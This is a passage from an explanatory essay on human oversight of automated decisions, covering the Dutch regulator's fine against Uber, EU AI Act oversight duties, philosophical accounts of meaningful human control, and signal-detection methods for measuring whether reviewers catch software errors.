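The largest penalty for automated decisions resulted from a separate complaint. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority (AP) took over the case because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR.

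The AP's decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers could not earn anything through Uber. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The AP says Uber has since stopped the violations.

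Uber disputes an important part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through software alone, which would suggest that it once did. Reuters' version is the one that fits Uber's dispute with the AP, since the regulator found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings.

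Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings. Dividing the fine by that number gives about €6.5 million per driver, a misleading figure because the 126 cover only one year of a longer period and leave out everyone whom the system suspended over suspected fraud. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected. The law also ties the maximum fine to a company's worldwide turnover. PPC Land calculates that Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover, less than half the maximum of 4%.

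Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Courts often reduce or cancel large GDPR fines on appeal, so the amount may change even if the main finding is upheld.

### What the fine leaves open

The fine establishes less about token involvement than its size suggests. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". If nobody was involved, the AP did not have to say how much involvement would have been enough. The fine therefore gives no direct guidance about the manager with the red candidates or the housing official, who both did something, however little.

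The 2023 ruling is still the better precedent for such cases. In that ruling, the appeal court examined permanent deactivations for fraud, which employees had at least nominally reviewed, whereas the AP fined Uber for temporary deactivations over suspected fraud and for temporary and permanent ones over low ratings. Both findings could be correct, because Uber could have used people for the first kind of decision and only software for the others.

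IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects the appeal to clarify the line between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in effect the decision. It might do so if Uber produces evidence that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, because the judges would then have to decide whether those reviews were meaningful. But if Uber cannot show any review, the judges can uphold the finding without deciding where that line falls.

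Uber commented that the temporary suspensions were usually brief. This is less an argument about human involvement than an argument that a short suspension does not affect a driver significantly, in which case Article 22 would not apply. That might depend on whether the driver loses one quiet afternoon or the week before the rent is due. If a suspension is significant, a review that starts after the software has blocked the account comes too late under the ICO's timing rule, even if it is thorough and leads to the driver's return.

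Another case could test decisions that people can hardly review individually. In a class action in the Netherlands, Stichting WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when it sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The appeal court had already treated some decisions of this kind as automated in 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*. A person can review a dismissal, but nobody can weigh the driver's circumstances every time a passenger requests a car. A platform cannot plausibly claim meaningful human involvement in those decisions, so it would have to show that they are not significant or that an exception to the ban applies.

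## What a reviewer needs in order to oversee a system

The housing official's click fails the legal tests for meaningful involvement, but those tests give his agency less help in arranging his work so that he catches the next duplicated month. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more useful here because it concerns what people must be able to do while they oversee a high-risk system. Several research groups have also tried to work out when such oversight succeeds.

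### What Article 14 requires

The first duty falls on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the people assigned to this work must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

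- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The second item requires only awareness of automation bias, and an official who has taken a course on it can still accept a wrong score.

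The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the housing case, the supplier might display the payslips beside the score and instruct the city to have an official read them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the city, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The city must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it has reason to think that normal use puts people at risk.

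Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff and resources. Like the Dutch regulator's guidance, it sets no minimum time for each case. But the housing official might reasonably argue that a city that expects him to finish forty files in a day is not giving him the "necessary support".

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the rule exists because a wrong match has serious consequences. It adds that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough to record both checks automatically in the logs.

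Two log entries do not prove that either person examined the face carefully. The second check is probably most useful if the second person doesn't know what the first concluded. The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

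None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning, but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. This amendment is separate from the plan to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

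The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already in use on the starting date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the housing agency might keep its software unchanged until then. The amendment sets no such deadline for a bank's old credit-scoring system.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A draft European standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026 as part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, which set a public enquiry period that ran until 7 October. The draft has sections on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, situations where real-time intervention is not technically possible, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. The Act's preamble is fairly lenient on that last point.

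### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to define effective oversight. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and concludes that the overseer needs four things. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which requires wanting to reduce risks while giving other people's interests due weight.

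An official with all four would open the payslips, notice that the software had counted March twice, correct the income and approve the claim. Oversight fails differently depending on which condition is missing.

A reviewer without causal power can find a mistake but can't do anything about it. The screen might offer only a "confirm" button, or it might have an "override" button that the software ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. The EDPS describes a real case from 2020, when the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

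Without epistemic access, the official sees only the number 87, even though he has a working override button and wants to use it well. He could reverse refusals at random, but that would help the cleaner only by chance. An explanation of the score might not be enough either. If the screen showed that her score was high because her income in March was high, this would be accurate, but he would still need the payslips to find the mistake.

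Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list mentions the system's output but not its input. The housing error is in the input, so a supplier could apparently give reviewers every ability on the list without showing them the one document that matters. Deployers must ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative, but data can meet that standard overall and still contain a wrong month for one person.

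Without self-control, the reviewer has the payslips open in front of him but fails to take them in. Severe lack of sleep could cause this, and so could work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats attention partly as a matter of job design, and recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

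If the housing official lacks fitting intentions, he sees the duplicated month and presses "confirm" anyway. He may dislike claimants, or he may not want to write the report the agency requires after every override. A reviewer's roles can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. The housing official has a similar conflict if his managers expect him both to empty the queue and to check it. Article 14 does little to ensure fitting intentions because it regulates what people do and can do rather than what they want.

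The official who knowingly confirms a wrong refusal also differs morally from the other three. In Sterz and colleagues' account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the official is responsible for the refusal. An official who could not override the score, or could not have known about the mistake, is not responsible for failing to correct it, even though his name is on the letter.

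People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. This finding concerns what people felt, so it doesn't establish that a real choice makes them better at preventing crashes. But it suggests that an agency shouldn't expect its staff to feel answerable for the results if their screen offers only "confirm".

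The official in the original housing case is harder to classify. He had the authority to change the result, and the payslips were four clicks away. He may have lacked knowledge or the will to look for it, or he may have been too rushed to make much of a choice. Sterz and colleagues accept that the same problem can affect different conditions in different contexts, and they deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough.

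That flexibility makes the definition difficult to prove wrong, because whenever a reviewer misses an error, somebody can say afterwards that his knowledge was insufficient. The definition is more useful for finding what needs repair than as a pass mark for inspectors to apply. For example, an agency whose officials cannot see the payslips needs a better screen, and one whose officials are exhausted probably needs more staff.

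The EDPS adopts the four conditions but describes the third as agency, meaning that reviewers must be able to override the system when appropriate. It argues that they can do this only if they do not fear consequences from their employer. Suppose the official is alert and well rested, but his manager disciplines people who override scores. He arguably has self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, since he could decide to take the risk, but he lacks agency in the EDPS's sense. The EDPS's version better identifies who should fix the problem, because only the employer can remove the threat.

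### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The four conditions describe a person who watches a system. Philosophers have also asked what it would mean for humans to control the whole arrangement, including its software, staff and rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed it for autonomous weapons, but they think it applies equally to automated decisions that rely on machine learning.

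They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. A woman with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, yet be unable to act on it. She is not to blame for staying inside, because her decision-making does not respond to that reason.

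Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness into a condition they call tracking. A system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and its response must change if the relevant facts or reasons change. They illustrate the idea with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

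The housing software made a similar mistake because it tracked employers' reports, whereas the reason for refusing rent support is income. The cleaner scored 87, just as she would have if she had really earned twice as much. An official who read her payslips could correct for this, and the official and the software together would then track her income, even though the software alone did not.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person, possibly a designer or a user, who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies the condition to the crash in Tempe. Designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough to satisfy it, because anyone in that role needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

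The official's signature therefore provides little oversight if he does not know how the program calculates income. The manager who set the threshold at 70 might be a better reviewer, provided she knows that the program counts every employer's report and accepts responsibility for the resulting refusals.

Tracking puts less weight on the power to intervene than Sterz and colleagues do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking bases control mainly on how well a system's behaviour matches people's reasons, and less on a causal link between controller and machine. For example, the agency's software might notice two identical wage reports for March and hold back any refusal until the cleaner had replied. If the manager understood this process and took responsibility for it, the arrangement might be under meaningful human control even if no official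 looked at the final decision. Under the GDPR the decision would still be automated, so an agency cannot prove "meaningful involvement" in the legal sense by showing "meaningful control" in the philosophical sense.

Kozlovski raises a difficulty for both conditions. The relevant reasons may not support a single best answer. For example, two job applicants can have such different strengths that neither is better overall. The same difficulty affects the threshold, because a lower one would catch more overclaims but also refuse more honest claimants, and reasonable people could disagree about where to set it. An inspector might be able to confirm that the manager had considered the right reasons, but not that 70 was the right number. The difficulty does not affect the duplicated month, since there is no good reason to count the same wages twice.

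### Three layers of oversight

The manager, the official and the supplier can each prevent different mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for organising such people. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, two of the paper's twenty authors, also helped to develop the four conditions, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

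The framework separates a task, such as deciding claims with the help of software, from oversight of that task. Overseers monitor the work, assess the risks, decide whether to act, and intervene if necessary. They then watch the results and repeat the process. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers, which they illustrate mainly with hospital examples.

| Layer | Purpose | Hospital example | Housing equivalent |
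|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they do harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient | The official removes the duplicated month before the refusal goes out |
| Systemic | Find patterns, then change the system or the way people work | A designer notices the model's performance drifting and retrains it | An analyst finds other claimants with merged employers and has the program repaired |
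| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining | A compliance officer makes the agency stop issuing refusals until the repair is finished |

People in different layers need to communicate. If the official corrects the cleaner's file without telling anyone, she gets her rent money, but the next claimant whose employers merge will have the same problem. Gaube and colleagues want people in the real-time layer to pass on risks they cannot deal with themselves, which requires somebody in the systemic layer whose job is to hear about those risks.

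Adding overseers can also make responsibility less clear. The researchers turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring exercise, they found a risk that responsibility would be blurred between two designated overseers. The two-person check for biometric matches clearly carries the same risk. The exercises tested whether the template was practical and useful for planning, but not whether organisations that fill it in go on to harm fewer people.

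Gaube and colleagues add that a reviewer who meets the four conditions today may not meet them in five years, a problem the conditions can obscure. People who rely on a system get less practice at the work it does. An official who has spent years confirming scores may no longer be good at working out income from payslips, so the agency has to check his competence when he starts and maintain it afterwards.

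### Whether a check can be meaningful without improving outcomes

The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful if people's active involvement is more than a formality and improves the quality of the system's decisions. It defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap considerably because the first already requires better decisions, so a check that does not improve decisions cannot be meaningful in the EDPS's sense.

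Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Their most demanding standard is that people and software together should do better than either alone, which requires reviewers to override wrong outputs and leave right ones in place. Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and would probably agree with the EDPS. But their four conditions describe the reviewer, who could meet all of them while overseeing software that made no mistakes.

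Regulators applying the tests for meaningful involvement would have to answer differently. Suppose the official reads the payslips, telephones the cleaner, thinks about her case for ten minutes, and still wrongly concludes that she earned both wages. His decision is poor, but he was meaningfully involved in it under the British draft criteria and California's definition. The EDPS does not contradict this, because it states that it is not offering a legal interpretation.

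Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also accept that control can be meaningful without good results, because in their account a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals. They regard human control as necessary for a good system, but not sufficient. For example, a city could decide to refuse as many claims as it could get away with, and its software and staff could carry out that policy faithfully.

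Outcomes can improve without meaningful human involvement. An official who approved every claim scored above 70 without opening a file would have enabled the cleaner to pay the rent. If most of the high scores were wrong, he would also make the agency's decisions more accurate on average. He would still fail the legal tests, because he never considered anyone's case.

The EDPS's definition is useful because it prevents an agency from defending a procedure that is careful but helps nobody. As a legal test, however, it would make the cleaner's rights depend on how well officials perform across many cases, which she cannot know when she opens her letter. It is better to call a check meaningful if the reviewer weighs the case and has the authority and competence to change the result, and effective if such checks reduce errors and harm. An agency should have to show that its checks are both meaningful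 and effective.

The AI Act seems to require some attention to results, since Article 14 uses the word "effectively" and states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks. It is less clear what proof regulators will demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that methods will range from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting. With a checklist, an inspector could establish that the housing official has an override button and a training certificate. To learn whether the official notices duplicated wages, the inspector would have to put files with that error in his queue and count how many he corrects.

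## Measuring whether review corrects errors

An inspector can test the housing official's review by adding files with duplicated wages to his queue and counting how many of those mistakes he corrects. This test does not measure how often he overturns correct refusals, so an official who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they propose studying error detection with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to study tasks in which people must tell a signal from a background that resembles it, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In human oversight, the signal a reviewer must detect is a wrong output.

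### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the agency's software proposes refusing rent support in 10,000 cases, and 500 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers A and B each check all the files and override 400 refusals.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong refusals overridden | 50 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Right refusals overridden | 350 of 9,500 | 50 of 9,500 |
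| Hit rate (H) | 10% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Errors left after review | 800 | 200 |

A misses 450 wrong refusals and overturns 350 right ones, leaving 800 errors, compared with 500 if nobody had checked. B misses 150 and overturns 50, leaving 200 errors. The override rate, which is the easiest figure for an agency to produce, is the same for both because each overturns 400 refusals.

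The theory separates two reasons why reviewers differ. Imagine that each file arouses a certain amount of suspicion, and that wrong outputs arouse more of it on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, describes how much suspicion a reviewer needs before overriding. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

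d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For A, z(H) is −1.28 and z(F) is −1.79, so d′ is about 0.5. For B, the values are 0.52 and −2.56, so d′ is about 3.1. Both are reluctant to override, with a c of about 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B.

Accuracy can change because an overseer gets better at telling good work from bad, or because the overseer has become more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that check other AI systems, points out that these two cases have opposite implications for design. Showing an official the payslips beside the score should raise his sensitivity. Telling him to be more sceptical may only lower his threshold for overturning a refusal, so that he corrects more wrong refusals but also overturns more correct ones.

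The formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. That may not be true in practice, but H and F mean the same thing either way. Perfect scores also need an adjustment, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual adjustment, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) apply in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, moves a perfect rate over N cases by 1/(2N), so an official who catches all 50 planted errors is counted as catching 99%.

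### When review reduces errors

Let p be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. Without review, the error rate is p. With review, the missed errors make up p(1 − H) of all decisions, and the spoiled ones make up (1 − p)F. Review reduces errors only if

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F < p

which simplifies to

pH > (1 − p)F.

For A, the left side is 0.5% and the right side 3.5%. For B, the figures are the other way round.

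The rule is harder to satisfy when the software makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer's hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. If A's and B's rates stayed the same, A would reduce errors only if the software was wrong more than 27% of the time, and B only if it was wrong more than about 0.75% of the time. If an agency improved its software until its error rate fell below that level, even B would increase errors.

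In practice the rates would probably change too. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated, and reading a benefits claim is a different task from searching an image. Still, an official who sees one wrong score a week may well want more evidence before calling a score wrong than one who sees ten a day.

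That is not necessarily a fault. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the person is, and how good or bad each result is. If all errors are equally bad, B's threshold is close to the best one for B's sensitivity, and A would do best by almost never overriding anything. Under those assumptions, better information might make A a useful reviewer, but a change of attitude would not.

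Errors are rarely equally bad. A wrong refusal may cost a claimant her home, while a wrong payment costs the city some money. If correcting a wrong output avoids harm K and spoiling a right one causes harm L, review does more good than harm when

pHK > (1 − p)FL.

Reviewer A corrects 50 wrong refusals and overturns 350 correct ones, so even A's review is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than seven times as bad as a wrong payment. Some people would accept that ratio for rent support. B is still the better reviewer on any weighting because B has more hits and fewer false alarms.

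All these sums are correct only if overriding a wrong output produces the right decision. The official might notice the duplicated month, delete both entries by mistake, and pay the cleaner too much. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, treats noticing an error and correcting it as separate steps. In some of its scenarios, people correct 80% of the errors that AI flags, and the failed corrections still take up their time. At that rate, 70 of B's 350 hits would still end in a wrong decision, leaving 270 errors instead of 200. H in the formulas should therefore be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.

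### Planting errors

One way to test whether reviewers catch wrong scores is to plant files whose right answer the tester already knows, because real files don't come with the errors marked. Airports in many countries have long done this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and in the United States those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. A benefits agency could add invented claims with duplicated wages to the review queue, as long as it removed them before any money or letters went out.

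Testers tend to plant mistakes they have already thought of, which may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that an automated checker of answers that AI drew from databases withheld every planted error of four kinds and 70–90% of the other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had actually produced. People may not show the same gap, but an agency should take its planted errors from past complaints and appeals rather than invent them.

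Planting errors also changes how well the reviewer finds them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that was present in a tenth of the displays. They found more of the targets in these ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each added display. The paper's later experiments suggest that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only with targets resembling the planted ones.

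A one-week test may therefore measure officials' performance when they are more alert than usual. If the agency plants errors all year, the extra alertness becomes normal and the measurement is fairer, but officials may get good at spotting duplicated months while missing other mistakes. Planting errors also may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

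Small tests are imprecise. If an official catches 35 of 50 planted errors, his true hit rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. Planted errors also don't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when most outputs are right. To measure those, the tester usually needs hundreds of files that somebody has already verified as correct, because B overrides only about one correct refusal in 190.

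### Checking the work again

The alternative is to have someone else decide real cases from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends an independent audit of finished work, in which the auditor does not know whether the worker had AI assistance. In the housing agency, a second official would see the payslips but not the score or the first official's decision, so that the same score could not mislead both.

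Starting with the overrides makes sense because the condition pH > (1 − p)F holds exactly when more than half of a reviewer's overrides are justified. An auditor who rechecked 100 overrides from each reviewer would find about 12 of A's justified and about 88 of B's. She could then tell that A was making things worse without estimating the software's error rate.

To find missed errors, she also has to sample the refusals that the reviewers confirmed. Out of 200 confirmed refusals, she could expect about nine wrong ones for A and three for B, so she would need a larger sample to measure the difference well. Even if an audit finds no errors, it must cover about 300 cases before the agency can be 95% confident that no more than 1% are wrong, according to a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts.

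A count of caught and missed errors leaves out some cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends distinguishing four results: a reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or refers an ambiguous case to someone else. The auditor has to follow referred cases to their final decision, because otherwise an official could improve his figures by sending every difficult case to his supervisor.

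### What time per case can show

Time per case is easy to collect because the software usually records it. If an official confirms a refusal after four seconds, and the payslips are four clicks away, he almost certainly did not read them. A log of which documents he opened could confirm this.

Above that minimum, speed is a poor measure of quality. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment. With an AI assistant, they spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by about five percentage points. In Lijo's example, the faster review is less accurate. One analyst spends 34 minutes checking an AI draft and corrects two wrong figures, while another reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes only if nobody has to deal with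 the wrong figures later.

Review time is more informative when combined with error counts. If B spends three minutes on each file, 10,000 files take 500 hours. The review removes 300 errors overall, so each error removed takes 100 minutes of review. That seems worthwhile if a wrong refusal leads to an appeal, a month of arrears and several telephone calls. Lijo does a similar calculation for tools that save time but let more errors through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

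### Outcomes that nobody sees

An auditor can check the cleaner's wages in March whether or not the agency paid her. But a bank's decision about a loan depends on a prediction of whether the applicant will repay. If the bank refuses her, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid, so a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it biases any study that counts only the loans the bank made.

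Random assignment solves part of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how to compare people's error rates with and without software advice, even if neither rate can be known. They applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received risk scores for a randomly selected share of bail hearings.

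The same reasoning applies to loans. A bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups, and its staff see scores only for the first group.

- With scores, staff approve 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid and 60 are not.
- Without scores, they approve 550, of which 500 are repaid and 50 are not.

Let R be the unknown number of people in each group who would repay a loan. Random assignment makes R about the same in both groups. An error is either a bad loan or a refusal of someone who would have repaid. With scores, there are 60 + (R − 540) errors, or R − 480. Without scores, there are 50 + (R − 500), or R − 450. The scores therefore prevent 30 errors, whatever R is.

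The method assumes that the score affects the result only through the decision. If staff told applicants their scores and some then became more careful with money, the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the decision.

The trial also compares people with and without advice, whereas oversight is usually supposed to improve on the software. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, distinguish two standards of success: people and software together should either outperform the software alone, or at least do no worse than people without it. The break-even rule tests the first, stricter standard, and the loan trial tests the second.

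The stricter standard is harder to test for loans, because the software would have approved some applicants whom the staff refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range for the difference between the staff's results and the software's, though the range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. A bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though it would lose some money. A court could hardly run the same experiment by releasing suspects it considered dangerous.

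### Reviewers who change during the trial

Most trials treat each case as a separate test, although the same person decides many cases and may come to rely on the software or learn to ignore it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They separate several effects, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after six months, officials who have never seen scores decide 80 of every 100 cases correctly. Officials who see scores for the first time get 86 right, and those who have had scores all along get 78 right.

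| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +6 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −8 |
| Global | Long use against no use | −2 |
| Skilling | No scores after long use, against no use ever | −5, if former users get 75 right |

A short trial would detect the gain of six but not the later loss. The negative skilling effect would mean that officials had become worse at the work itself, a risk that Schlicker and colleagues also raise for physicians who rely on AI.

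Randomising case by case, as in Wisconsin, does not avoid the problem, because an official who sees scores in half his files brings the habits he forms there to the other half. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial looked for such carry-over and found none, but its researchers acknowledged that their test might have been too weak. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) similarly warns that an experiment's design can itself affect how people decide, and so bias the result.

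Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising officials instead. Some always see scores, some never do, and others start or stop seeing them on different dates. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many more people. A trial with five periods has ten different schedules, and a small agency may not have even ten officials. Such an agency could more easily repeat its planted errors and blind rechecks every few months and watch for a decline, though it could not be sure that the software caused it.

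### What an auditor should ask for

*Human review*, from the audit toolkit of the ICO, the British data protection regulator, is a reasonable starting point. It recommends that organisations log every override with the reason, document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI, presumably to see whether they stand by their judgment.

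The log alone is not enough, because a wrong refusal that the official confirmed never appears in it. An auditor should also ask for:

- blind rechecks of both overridden and confirmed outputs, as numbers of cases and not only percentages;
- results for each kind of error, since an official who always spots duplicated wages may never notice a missing disability;
- evidence that the final decision was right, and that the reason for the override was the actual fault;
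- who chose the planted errors, and whether reviewers could recognise them;
- new results after each major software update, because a change in p can turn useful review into harmful review.

Such testing is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that it takes specialist skills and that there is no agreement on how often to repeat it. The paper suggests testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. Rechecking a hundred overrides is cheap enough to do routinely, and an agency could keep larger studies for reviewers or types of case with poor results.

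### When there is no agreed right answer

Someone must decide which outputs were wrong before any of these measures can be used. That is easy for duplicated wages and much harder for a shortlist of job applicants. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, but point out that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Several reasonable standards exist, and software often cannot satisfy all of them at once, so the same override could be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

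It is also unclear who decides what counts as an error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment software supplier that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether that choice binds the reviewer at the employer using the software. If it does, a private supplier has in effect decided what counts as discrimination in the employer's hiring. If it does not, two employers could use identical software and report very different error rates.

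An auditor should therefore ask who chose the standard and whether they chose it before seeing the results. Otherwise an employer can pick whichever standard makes its reviewers look best. The auditor can also ask for the figures under a second standard to see whether the conclusion changes.

The employer can measure some aspects of review without an agreed right answer. It could give similar reviewers the same application with a high score, a low score or no score. If their decisions follow the score, the software is influencing them strongly, whether or not the score is fair. The employer could also compare reviewers who work independently without scores. If they often disagree about the same applicant, there may be no stable human judgment to check the software against.

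## What experiments show about people reviewing AI advice

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a large experiment on whether people correct biased advice. Hiring and lending professionals received advice either from software that discriminated or from software designed not to.

### Advice from a biased system

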